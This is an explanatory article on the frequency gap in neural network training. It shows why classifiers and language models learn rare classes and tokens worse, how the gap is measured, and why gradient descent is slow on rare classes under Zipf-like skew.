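# Why neural networks learn rare classes and rare tokens worse than frequent ones

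## Skewed class frequencies and how a classifier is trained on them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a species for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Classes seldom have equal numbers of examples. A photo collection has far more pictures of house sparrows than of rare warblers, and English text contains "the" far more often than "warbler". Networks trained on skewed data learn the frequent classes sooner than the rare ones and usually end up better at them. The most frequent classes are called head classes, the least frequent are called tail classes, and the difference in performance between them is called the frequency gap.

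A network trained on skewed classes can fail almost completely on the rare ones. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) reports results for an ordinary image network trained on 1,000 kinds of object, some with over a thousand pictures and some with five. The network correctly named 40.9% of test pictures from classes with more than 100 training pictures, but only 0.4% from classes with fewer than 20, where random guessing would get 0.1%. The network was small and had no correction for the skew, so these figures are a low baseline.

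### How a network learns from labelled examples

For every input the network computes one score per class, the logit, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. During training the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{d} e^{z_d}}$$

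Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss then depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$\ell = -\log p_y$$

The loss is 0.41 nats if the correct class is the one with probability 0.67, and 2.41 nats if it is the one with probability 0.09. (The unit is the nat because the loss uses the natural logarithm.) A network that assigned probability 1 to the correct class would have a loss of zero.

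Training uses gradient descent to lower the average of this loss over the training examples in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how much the average loss would change for a slight increase in each weight, and then moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Going through the whole dataset for every step takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) train on a skewed set of 115,846 pictures in minibatches of 256, so a class with five pictures appears in about one step out of 90.

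A network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones, so researchers hold some data back. They set the weights on the training split, compare settings on the validation split, and measure final performance on the test split.

### The average loss weights each class by its frequency

Nothing in this procedure refers to how common a class is. Frequency comes in through the average. Suppose class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the examples, and the mean loss on those examples is $\ell_c$. Then the average loss over all examples is

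$$L = \sum_c \pi_c\,\ell_c$$

Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, writes the loss of a language model as an average over classes, each weighted by its frequency. A class with 1% of the examples has a weight of 1%, so the loss on it can be very high without raising the average much.

In a two-class problem with 99 majority examples for every minority example, an untrained network that gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on every example. If it then learns only the base rate, it gives the majority class a probability of 99% for every input. Its loss drops to 0.01 on majority examples and rises to 4.6 on minority examples. The average loss still falls by 92%, to 0.056, and accuracy reaches 99%, although the network cannot tell the two classes apart.

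In a 99:1 problem, learning the minority class reduces the average loss only a little. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024) contrast the same ratio with language, which is skewed in a different way.

### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model is a classifier with one class for each token in a large, fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and a tokenizer splits the text into them. At each position, the network receives the tokens so far and computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and the token that actually comes next is the label. *SimReg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language model training this way, with the same cross-entropy loss that image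 classifiers use. A passage of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labelled examples without anyone labelling them by hand.

A language model has one class for each token in its vocabulary. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens, and Kim compares vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. With 50,000 classes, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

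How often each of these classes occurs follows a pattern that the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous. Rank the words of a long text by how often they occur. Zipf's law says that frequency is proportional to one over rank, so the second word is half as common as the top one, the third is a third as common, and so on. For a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the share of the token at rank $k$ is

$$\pi_k = \frac{1/k}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1d}$$

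With 50,000 tokens, the sum in the denominator is about 11.4, so the top token makes up about 9% of the text. The top 100 tokens make up about 46%, and the top 1,000 about 66%. The remaining 34% is spread over the 49,000 tokens beyond rank 1,000, each of which is at least a thousand times rarer than the top one. The last token accounts for fewer than two in every million tokens of text. In the GPT-2 run, each minibatch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or a little over half a million predictions. Under Zipf's law, the top token would be the right answer about 46,000 times in such a minibatch, and the last token about once.

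Real text comes close to this, except among very rare words. Kunstner and colleagues counted tokens in two standard text collections with three kinds of tokenizer and found frequencies of roughly one over rank each time. Kunstner and Bach (2025) found a reasonable match on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. Kim found that the 2,500 most frequent words cover 74.4% of one large web corpus and 75.5% of another, close to the 74% the formula gives, although Kim counts words and the example above counts tokens. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* notes that the frequency of very rare words drops much faster than one over rank, so the example probably overstates the last ranks' share of the text.

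The effect of this skew on training depends on how fast frequency falls with rank. Kunstner and Bach study a family of distributions in which the frequency of the $k$-th most common token is proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$, with Zipf's law at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$, all tokens are equally common. At $\alpha = 2$, the top token alone takes 61% of the text and everything beyond rank 1,000 takes 0.06%, so neglecting those rare tokens barely raises a network's average loss. Under Zipf's law, individual tokens still differ hugely in frequency, but the decline is slow enough that the rare ones add up. This is heavy-tailed imbalance, in which each rare class is tiny but all the rare classes together hold a large share of the data.

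If a network predicts the 1,000 most frequent tokens perfectly but has learned nothing about the others, its loss on those others is still 10.8 nats, and its average loss is 3.7 nats, about a third of the starting value. In the 99:1 problem, a network that predicts the majority class perfectly but has learned nothing about the minority has only 1% of its starting loss left. A two-class network can therefore reach a low average loss without learning its minority class, but a language model cannot do so without learning its rare tokens.

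### Long-tailed image datasets

The image datasets that made deep learning famous are roughly balanced by design. To study skew, researchers have either removed examples from a balanced dataset or used one that is naturally unbalanced. They usually measure skew by the imbalance ratio, which is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, deleted pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 500 training examples per class, so that the class sizes fall off exponentially. Their versions have ratios from 10 to 200, and those in common use have ratios of 10, 50 and 100, according to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021). *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, the source of the 40.9% and 0.4% above, introduced ImageNet-LT (objects)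 and Places-LT (scenes), which were sampled from two big collections according to a power law. The class sizes in iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal pictures, were already uneven because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others, as Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) point out in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*. These datasets are still the standard benchmarks in recent work such as *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026). Zhu and colleagues give the following counts.

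| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (most skewed of the common versions) | 100 | 10,847 | 5 to 500 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 5 to 1,280 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 5 to 4,980 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 2 to 1,000 | 500 | 3 |

The last column differs from the usual practice with text, where the held-out data normally have the same skew as the training data. Here the training data are skewed but the test data are balanced, so a rare class counts as much as a common one in the final score.

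None of these datasets contains a class a thousand times rarer than its most common one, whereas such classes make up a third of the data in the Zipf example. The rarest image classes also hold a small share of the images. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 136 ImageNet-LT classes with fewer than 20 images each hold 1,643 of the 115,846 training images. That is 1.4%, not much more than the minority's share in the 99:1 problem. Adding the medium-sized classes raises the share to 23%, but the rarest classes, on which the plain network scored 0.4%, contribute almost nothing to the average loss it was minimising.

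### Three reasons a rare class can do badly

A rare class has a small weight in the average, but its results can also be poor because the network learns it slowly, because the network has few examples to generalise from, or because the class is inherently hard to predict. The remedies differ, so it matters which causes are present.

Slow learning of rare tokens is visible in the training loss. When Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with plain gradient descent on minibatches, the loss on the most frequent tokens fell, while the loss on the rarest tokens, which together made up a tenth of the text, hardly changed in 15,000 steps. The network had plenty of examples of these rare tokens as a group but had not yet fitted them. Training for longer can help, as can a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

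Scarcity is a separate problem. A network may fit all five of its warbler pictures and still fail to recognise a sixth, because five pictures do not show how warblers vary. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove an upper bound on each class's error that is, other things being equal, inversely proportional to the square root of its number of training examples. The bound for a class with 5 pictures is thus ten times as large as for a class with 500. The actual error can be much lower than the bound, particularly where the network can reuse features learned from the bigger classes.

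Sharma and colleagues tested how much scarcity matters by itself. They trained separate networks for the frequent, middling and rare classes, each starting from a network trained on all the data. They then assumed they knew which of the three groups each test picture belonged to. With this hint, accuracy on the rare classes matched accuracy on the frequent ones, and they concluded that competition from bigger classes does more harm than a shortage of pictures. The result probably overstates accuracy on the rare classes somewhat, since on ImageNet-LT the hint also cuts the choice from 1,000 classes to 136. Slow learning and scarcity can also both play a part. Zhu and colleagues find that tail classes have both a higher training error and a larger drop from training to test performance.

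How hard something is to predict is not necessarily linked to how frequent it is, as Cui and colleagues remark about images. "Faso" is a rare word, for example, but it is almost certain to be the next word after "Burkina". Still, language has a good deal of real uncertainty, much of it about rare words. Sun and colleagues contrast a picture of a cat, which keeps the same label, with the word "walls", which can follow both "The cat jumps over" and "A child paints near". Many other words would fit in either place. Thousands of surnames could follow "Her name was Dr", and if the one that did had a true probability of one in a thousand, even a perfect model would have a loss of 6.9 nats on it.

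Kim's smaller models have an average loss of 11 to 13 nats per word on the rarest 20,000 words, depending on the vocabulary. We can't tell from this average alone how much of the loss comes from poor learning, because even the best possible predictor with the same context would have some loss, which no change to the training procedure can remove.

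## How the gap is measured on training and validation data

### Recall by class group

Researchers who work on images usually measure the frequency gap in recall. The recall of a class is the share of its pictures that the network classifies correctly, so a network that recognizes 20 out of 50 warbler pictures has a recall of 40% on warblers. Averaging recall over all classes gives a class-balanced metric, in which every class counts equally regardless of its size. This average equals ordinary accuracy on a balanced test set, but the two can differ greatly on a skewed one. In the 99:1 problem, the network with 99% accuracy has a recall of 100% on the common class and 0% on the rare one, for an average of 50%.

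A single average can't show a gap, so researchers also report recall by group. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* introduced the usual division into classes with more than 100 training pictures, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20. Zhu and colleagues call these the head, medium and tail groups. Their 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet-LT without correction for the skew, has a test recall of 66.0% on head classes, 38.1% on medium classes and 8.8% on tail classes, with an average of 44.9% over all classes. Only 136 of the 1,000 classes are in the tail group, so if the network misclassified every tail picture, the average would drop by just 1.2 points. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues warn that high accuracy over all classes does not imply high accuracy on the rare ones. In iNaturalist, where 40% of classes are in the tail group, tail recall affects the average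 much more.

The word "tail" means different things in different datasets. The limits of 20 and 100 pictures don't suit the small CIFAR sets, so Zhu and colleagues group those classes by size rank instead. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they put the three largest in the head group and the four smallest in the tail group. In the mildest skewed version, the smallest class still has 500 training pictures, five times the minimum for a head class in ImageNet-LT. Comparing a tail recall of 90% on one dataset with 9% on another is therefore a poor way to judge which method is better.

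Recall does not count false alarms. A network that labels every small brown bird a warbler has high recall on warblers but low precision, which is the share of its "warbler" labels that are right. On a balanced test set, these errors lower recall on the other brown birds, but someone who looks only at the results for rare classes will miss them. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* adds the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, for a test that includes pictures of classes absent from the training data. Recall also does not measure confidence, so a correct answer counts the same whether the network gave it a probability of 40% or 99%.

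### Losses by token group

Even a very good language model's top guess is often the wrong token, so researchers mostly compare losses. Kunstner and colleagues sort the tokens by frequency and divide them into ten groups that each hold about 10% of the text. With Zipf's law and 50,000 tokens, the first group would contain one or two tokens and the last about 34,000. Because all groups hold the same amount of text, the overall loss is the mean of the ten group losses, which makes each group's contribution easy to see. However, the last group contains two thirds of the vocabulary, so its loss could fall because the network has learned a few thousand of those tokens well and the rest not at all.

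Another way to separate rare tokens from frequent ones is to set a limit on the count. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, choose a rank and put every token that occurs no more often than the token at that rank into the minority. They split the average loss into a majority part and a minority part, both divided by the total number of examples. The minority part is therefore the minority's share of the data times its mean loss. It can be small because the network predicts the rare tokens well or because there are few of them, so it has to be divided by that share before any comparison.

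Kim compares the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words with the loss on the 20,000 rarest, using text that was not in the training data. When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Kim adds up the losses on the pieces, so that networks with different vocabularies can be compared. One network has 85 million weights, not counting its embeddings (the tables that represent tokens as lists of numbers), and was trained on 30 billion tokens with the smallest vocabulary. Its loss is 3.8 nats on the frequent words and 10.2 on the rare ones.

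Kim's group averages probably count each word equally, which would explain why the loss for the 2,500 words is 3.8 when the same network's overall loss is only 3.0. These words supply about three quarters of both the text and the total loss, so weighting them by frequency should give a mean near 3. Counting them equally gives more weight to the less common words among them, which raises the average. The averaging method can evidently change a group's result by about 0.8 nats.

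If each token counts equally over the whole vocabulary, the result is the token-balanced loss, which Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, define as

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,y_i=v}\ell_i$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ is the correct answer, and the inner sum is the total loss on those occasions. In the Zipf example, the top 1,000 tokens carry 66% of the weight in the ordinary average and 2% in this one.

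Pinto and colleagues trained a language model on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Between no weight decay and the strongest setting they compared, the average training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068 nats, which is easy to overlook, while the token-balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. All four losses are tiny because the network had nearly memorised the reviews, with a training accuracy of almost 99%. The loss on new reviews could not be this low, because real text is too unpredictable.

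### Rare tokens have a high loss even under a perfect model

Without context, a model minimizes its average loss by giving every token a probability equal to its frequency. Its loss on a token with frequency $\pi$ is then $-\log \pi$, which is 2.3 nats for a token that makes up 10% of the text and 13.8 nats for one that occurs once in a million tokens. Even the best model without context therefore has a gap of 11.5 nats between these two tokens.

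The Zipf example with 50,000 tokens shows how badly this can mislead. The comparison is between the untrained network, which spreads its probability evenly, and a model that has learned only the token frequencies.

| Loss in nats | Untrained network | Knows the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Token at rank 1,000 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Least frequent token | 10.8 | 13.3 |
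| Average over the text | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Token-balanced loss | 10.8 | 12.3 |

The average loss falls by 3.2 nats, and the token-balanced loss rises by 1.5. All tokens beyond about rank 4,400, or 91% of the vocabulary, end up with a higher loss than before training, because the even distribution gave them more probability than their frequency justified and the model has corrected that. Without context, the even distribution minimizes the token-balanced loss, which in effect treats all tokens as equally common. An increase in the loss on rare tokens, or in the token-balanced loss, therefore doesn't prove that a network has got worse at predicting rare tokens.

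Real language models do see the context, and it can make a rare token easy to predict. The loss on token $v$ in context $c$ splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(v \mid c) = -\log \pi_v - \log\frac{p(v \mid c)}{\pi_v}$$

The last term is the pointwise mutual information, the amount by which the context reduces the loss on this token. For the one-in-a-million token to have a loss of only 2.3 nats, the context must raise its probability 100,000-fold. "Burkina" raises the probability of "Faso" that much, but "Dr" seldom does so for a surname.

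Subtracting the loss from $-\log \pi_v$ gives a way to compare how much the context helps with rare and frequent tokens, but the result depends on where the frequencies come from. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "salt" and "coriander" after "The soup was seasoned with". A language model's loss is 2.96 bits on "salt" and 8.58 bits on "coriander" (one bit is 0.69 nats). With frequencies from a standard word list, the context reduces the loss by 11.7 bits on "salt" and 11.5 on "coriander", so nearly all of the gap between the two words comes from their frequencies. With frequencies estimated from the language model itself, the reductions are 16.7 and 22.9 bits, and the context seems to help far more with "coriander". Hopton and colleagues conclude that the loss and $-\log \pi_v$ should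 come from the same distribution.

Word counts also overstate $-\log \pi$ on average, even when their estimates of $\pi$ are right on average. Suppose a word is expected to occur three times in a sample and is equally likely to occur two or four times. The mean of $\log 2$ and $\log 4$ is $\log 2.83$, which is less than $\log 3$, so the mean estimate of $-\log \pi$ is slightly too high. The error grows as counts get smaller, so it is largest for rare words, whose frequency matters most here.

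### Excess loss

Subtracting $-\log \pi_v$ from a network's loss shows how much the network improves on a model that uses only frequencies. The excess loss, which is the network's loss minus that of a perfect model given the same context, shows how much it could still improve. Nobody knows the perfect model's loss on real text, so researchers use the loss of a strong reference model instead.

Subtracting a reference model's loss from that of the model being trained comes up mostly in work on choosing training data. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) points out that an example can have a high loss because its label is ambiguous or wrong, so more training on it would be wasted. The method trains a second, smaller network on separate data and subtracts that network's loss. *Rho-1* (2024) applies the same subtraction to single tokens. It trains a reference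 model on a curated set of texts, computes the excess loss on every token of a larger collection, and trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. As *ssToken* (2025) recounts, the loss on some tokens starts high and stays high when a well-trained model continues training, and *Rho-1* treats these tokens as noisy or too difficult. Ranking by raw loss would place them among the tokens most in need of training.

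The frequency gap can also be measured by averaging the excess loss over the same groups as the raw loss. Kim's figures allow a rough estimate if the word groups are comparable across the runs. With the smallest vocabulary, Kim's 85-million-weight network has an excess loss, relative to the 450-million-weight network, of 0.08 nats on frequent words and 0.5 nats on rare ones. The gap is therefore about 0.4 nats in excess loss, compared with 6.4 nats in raw loss.

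The other 6 nats may still be avoidable, because the reference may be bad at rare words too. This one was trained on only a third as much text as the smaller network. With the largest vocabulary, its loss on rare words is 1.0 nat higher than the smaller network's, so the excess loss is negative. A reference model also has a frequency gap, and subtracting its loss removes whatever part of the gap the two models share. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* works with a reference that reaches only 62% accuracy, but choosing useful examples doesn't require as good a reference as measuring how much loss could be removed.

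### Text from a known distribution

The perfect loss is available if the researcher generates the text. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, built an artificial language of 2,048 tokens whose frequencies fall slightly faster than under Zipf's law. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one, and Kar knows them all. The gap between the true probabilities $P$ and the network's probabilities $p$ in a context $c$ is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

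$$D(c) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{P(v \mid c)}{p(v \mid c)}$$

It is zero if the network gets every probability right and positive otherwise. It also equals the expected excess loss over a perfect model in that context, so no reference model is needed.

Kar trained a small network on 520,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens. With minibatch gradient descent and momentum (each step also carries along part of the previous ones), it reached a test loss of 3.47 nats and an average divergence of 0.09. Nearly all of the loss, about 3.37 nats, came from the randomness of the artificial language. The test loss alone could not have distinguished this network from a poor one in an easier language. Kar averages the divergence over contexts and does not work out how much of it comes from rare tokens. Real text also has dependencies over thousands of tokens that such a language lacks, so the method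 is better for testing explanations than for measuring the gap in practice.

### Average predictions compared with frequencies

There is also a check that works on real data without a reference model. It uses the output bias, a number $b_c$ that most classifiers add to the logit of class $c$ for every input. The gradient of the loss with respect to $b_c$ is $p_c - 1$ on examples of class $c$ and $p_c$ on all others. Averaged over the training set, this gives

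$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_c - f_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability that the network gives to class $c$ and $f_c$ is the class's share of the training data. At a stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, the two must be equal for every class. Kar therefore measures the log ratio

$$r_c = \log\frac{\bar p_c}{f_c}$$

which is zero at any stationary point, however rare the class. A negative value means that the network gives the class too little probability overall, either because training is incomplete or because the optimizer settles somewhere else. The argument needs a bias without a penalty. Weight decay on the bias adds a term to the gradient and moves the balance point.

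In Kar's artificial language, the mean log ratio on the rarest tokens was −0.22 after training with gradient descent and momentum, so these tokens received about 80% of the probability implied by their frequency. Gradient descent has no systematic error at its stationary points, so Kar takes the −0.22 as a sign of incomplete training. Kar also treats it as the limit of what the measurement can resolve, so smaller deviations under another optimizer are not evidence that the optimizer is flawed.

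Zhu and colleagues make almost the same comparison on images. On the most skewed version of CIFAR-100-LT, the mean predicted probability of tail classes was on average 72% below their frequency, while that of head classes was 4% above. On ImageNet-LT, the shortfall for tail classes was 13%. These networks have output biases, so the shortfalls would vanish at a stationary point of the plain loss on the same images. Incomplete training, weight decay and random cropping could each explain the shortfalls, but we can't tell from these figures which did.

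A log ratio of zero is only weak evidence that a model has learned a class. The model that predicts only the class frequencies has a ratio of zero on every class, even though it can't tell any input from another. So does the network in the 99:1 problem that gives the majority class 99% probability on every input and has a recall of zero on the minority class. The ratio only detects when a class gets too little probability overall, so the excess loss is needed to detect probability assigned to the wrong inputs.

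### Training gap and generalisation gap

All these measures can be taken on training examples or on new ones. The training gap is the frequency gap on the training examples. The generalisation gap is the drop from training to validation or test performance, measured separately for each frequency group. A large training gap means that the network has not fitted its rare examples. If the training gap is small but performance on new examples drops much more for rare classes than for frequent ones, the scarcity of examples is the more likely cause.

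On ImageNet-LT, Zhu and colleagues find that the uncorrected network both fits tail classes poorly and generalises poorly on them. Its recall on head classes is high in training and testing. On tail classes, its training recall is lower, and its test recall is only about half its training recall. If their reported test recall of 8.8% comes from the same run, training recall on tail classes would be about 18%. The network would then misclassify about four in five of the tail images it was trained on, and this failure would account for more of its test error than poor generalisation.

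Zhu and colleagues combine the two problems in one number. For a group $g$ with training recall $R^{\text{tr}}$ and test recall $R^{\text{te}}$, both in per cent, the preference score is

$$P_g = \left(100 - R_g^{\text{tr}}\right) + 100\,\frac{R_g^{\text{tr}} - R_g^{\text{te}}}{R_g^{\text{tr}}}$$

The first term is the training error, and the second is the generalisation gap as a percentage of the training recall. A lower score is better. The model imbalance level $I$ is the highest of the three group scores minus the lowest.

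The calculation below is for a network trained on Places-LT with mild logit adjustment, which shifts each class's logit according to its frequency.

| | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recall | 84.15 | 84.90 | 82.74 |
| Test recall | 35.46 | 28.86 | 20.39 |
| Training error | 15.85 | 15.10 | 17.26 |
| Relative drop to test | 57.86 | 66.01 | 75.36 |
| Preference score | 73.71 | 81.11 | 92.62 |

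The level is 92.62 − 73.71, or about 19 points. The drop between training and testing accounts for 17.5 of these, and the training error for only 1.4. The network fits all three groups about equally well but recognises far fewer new pictures from the tail. The uncorrected network on ImageNet-LT is quite different, but the level alone doesn't show this, so the two terms are worth reporting separately.

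Zhu and colleagues add that a network can have a low level and still perform poorly. A network with a training recall of 10% and a test recall of 5% in every group would score 140 in all three groups and have a perfect level of zero. The level also doesn't show which group does worst, and a strong correction can make that the head group.

More memorisation can raise or lower the preference score even when test recall stays the same. For example, three networks with a test recall of 9% on tail classes and training recalls of 18%, 30% and 90% would score 132, 140 and 100. The second would look worse than the first and the third much better, though all three recognise new tail-class pictures equally well. A change in the score therefore means little without the test recalls.

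### Noise in small groups

Rare classes are also the hardest to measure. A class with five training pictures can only have a training recall of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. In iNaturalist, which has three test pictures per class, the test recall of a class changes in steps of 33 points. Even with the 50 test pictures per class of ImageNet-LT, the measured recall of a class with a true recall of 10% has a standard error of about 4 points. Pooling the 136 tail classes reduces the error to roughly 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues work with groups of classes because computing the relative drop requires dividing by the training recall, which can be zero for a single class.

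Results also vary more between training runs on tail classes. For one logit-adjusted network on the most skewed version of CIFAR-100-LT, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.5 points on tail classes and 0.5 points on all classes together. These figures reflect the randomness of training but not the choice of test images, which was the same in each run. Zhu and colleagues trained the uncorrected networks only once because of the cost, so differences of a point or two from those baselines may be due to chance.

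For text, small samples affect the token-balanced loss most. If 50,000 tokens follow Zipf's law, a validation set of a million tokens would contain the rarest one fewer than two times on average, and about one time in six it would be missing and have to be left out of the loss. A token that occurs once gets the same weight as "the", even though its loss comes from a single prediction. Grouping tokens so that each group makes up 10% of the text avoids this, because each group's loss is then averaged over 100,000 predictions.

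### Training on each text only once

Image networks typically see each training picture many times, 200 times in most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, while large language models often go through their training text only once. In a single pass, the training loss at each step is computed on new text before the model is updated on it, so it is close to a validation loss. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two losses stay near each other throughout training.

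For such a model, the logged losses don't distinguish the training gap from the generalisation gap. If a token has appeared five times and the loss on its sixth appearance is high, the network may have failed to fit the first five cases, or it may have fitted them but be unable to use them in a new sentence. Finding out which would require pausing training and recomputing the losses on the earlier text with the current weights. A close match between average training and validation losses doesn't show which explanation is right, since frequent tokens could dominate both averages.

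Smaller experiments often repeat their text, so the distinction between training and validation loss matters again. Pinto and colleagues trained their smaller models on 640,000 sequences drawn from a set of 25,000 reviews, which is why the losses were so close to zero. Kunstner and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the same text dozens of times. With plain minibatch gradient descent, the validation loss on the rarest tokens, like the training loss, fell little or not at all. Since the network had hardly begun to fit these tokens in training, overfitting can't explain the gap in that run.

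## Why gradient descent learns rare classes late

Gradient descent learns rare classes late mainly because each class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its frequency. The effect is easiest to see in the last layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class.

### Pull and push on one class's weights

The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers $h$, its features. The last layer computes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is that class's list of output weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is the gradient for the bias $b_c$ multiplied by $h$, or $(p_c - 1)h$ on examples of class $c$ and $p_c h$ on all others. With a step size of $\eta$, gradient descent therefore changes $w_c$ by

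$$\Delta w_c = \eta\Big[\pi_c\,\big\langle(1-p_c)\,h\big\rangle_{c} \;-\; \sum_{j\neq c}\pi_j\,\big\langle p_c\,h\big\rangle_{j}\Big]$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle_j$ is the mean over the examples of class $j$. The first term is a pull towards the features of the class's own examples, which raises its logit on similar inputs. The second is a push away from the features of all other examples. Zhu and colleagues call them the reward and the penalty.

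The pull contains the factor $\pi_c$, so if the network predicts two classes equally badly and one is a thousand times rarer, the rare one gets a thousandth of the pull. The push lacks this factor and depends instead on how much probability the network wrongly gives to class $c$, which is the same for every class at the start of training.

Zhu and colleagues calculate the net change in $w_c$ for an untrained network that gives all $C$ classes equal probability and has the same positive features for every input. The change is proportional to $n_c - N/C$, the class's size minus the average class size. ImageNet-LT averages 116 images per class, so this difference is about +1,164 for the largest class, which has 1,280 images, and −111 for the smallest, which has five. The first step therefore lowers the smallest class's logit, even on its own five images. The calculation covers only this step.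 As $p_c$ falls, the push from other classes' images weakens, and the small pull from the class's own images begins to matter.

### The weighted quadratic

Kunstner and colleagues use a deliberately oversimplified problem to show what the factor $\pi_c$ does over many steps. Each class $k$ has a single weight $w_k$ and a loss of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$, so the best value is zero and all classes are equally hard. The average loss is $\sum_k \pi_k\,\tfrac12 w_k^2$. Its gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $\pi_k w_k$, so each step multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$, and after $t$ steps

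$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

A step size of $\eta = 1/\pi_1$ reduces the error of the most frequent class to zero in one step, and a larger step size overshoots. Under Zipf's law, this step size gives $\eta\pi_k = 1/k$, so the fraction of class $k$'s initial error that remains after $t$ steps is $(1-1/k)^t$. The error falls to 1% of its initial value after 44 steps for class 10, about 4,600 for class 1,000, and about 230,000 for class 50,000.

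If all 50,000 classes start with the same error, 43% of the average loss remains after 100 steps, 24% after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000. In the 99:1 problem, the minority class also takes a long time to learn, about 450 steps, but the first step removes 99% of the average loss.

When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, a bigger vocabulary slows training further. Kunstner and Bach show for a simple language model that the number of steps must grow with vocabulary size if frequencies fall as slowly as under Zipf's law, or more slowly. In the talk *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, Kunstner says that under Zipf's law the number of steps grows in proportion to vocabulary size. If frequencies fall faster than under Zipf's law, the number of steps doesn't depend on vocabulary size, because rare tokens contribute too little to the loss to matter.

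### Why a larger step fails

All classes share one step size, and the most frequent class limits how large it can be. In the weighted quadratic, a step size 1,000 times larger would eliminate the error of class 1,000 in a single step, but it would also multiply the error of class 1 by −999 at every step. Class 1 overshoots but still converges when the step size is between $1/\pi_1$ and $2/\pi_1$. Beyond $2/\pi_1$, its error grows without limit. A larger step size could therefore at best halve the step counts above.

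In a real classifier, the softmax links the classes, since raising one probability lowers the others. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, show that the problem remains despite this link. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on newspaper text. Then they froze everything but the output layer, removed the attention layer that combines information from different positions, and finally gave every token the same input vector. The last version can only learn how frequent each token is, yet gradient descent still stalled above the lowest achievable loss.

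In this model, the gradient for each logit is the token's current probability minus its true frequency. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the token at rank 10,000 should end up with twice the probability of the token at rank 20,000, which requires a gap of $\log 2 = 0.69$ between their logits. Training starts with no gap, and a step of size $1/\pi_1$ can widen it by at most 0.00005, so it takes at least 14,000 steps. Yadav and colleagues use such pairs to prove a lower bound on the number of steps, which grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. They also show that step sizes above roughly the logarithm of the vocabulary size are unstable near the solution. This agrees with the weighted quadratic, because $1/\pi_1$ grows like that logarithm under Zipf's law.

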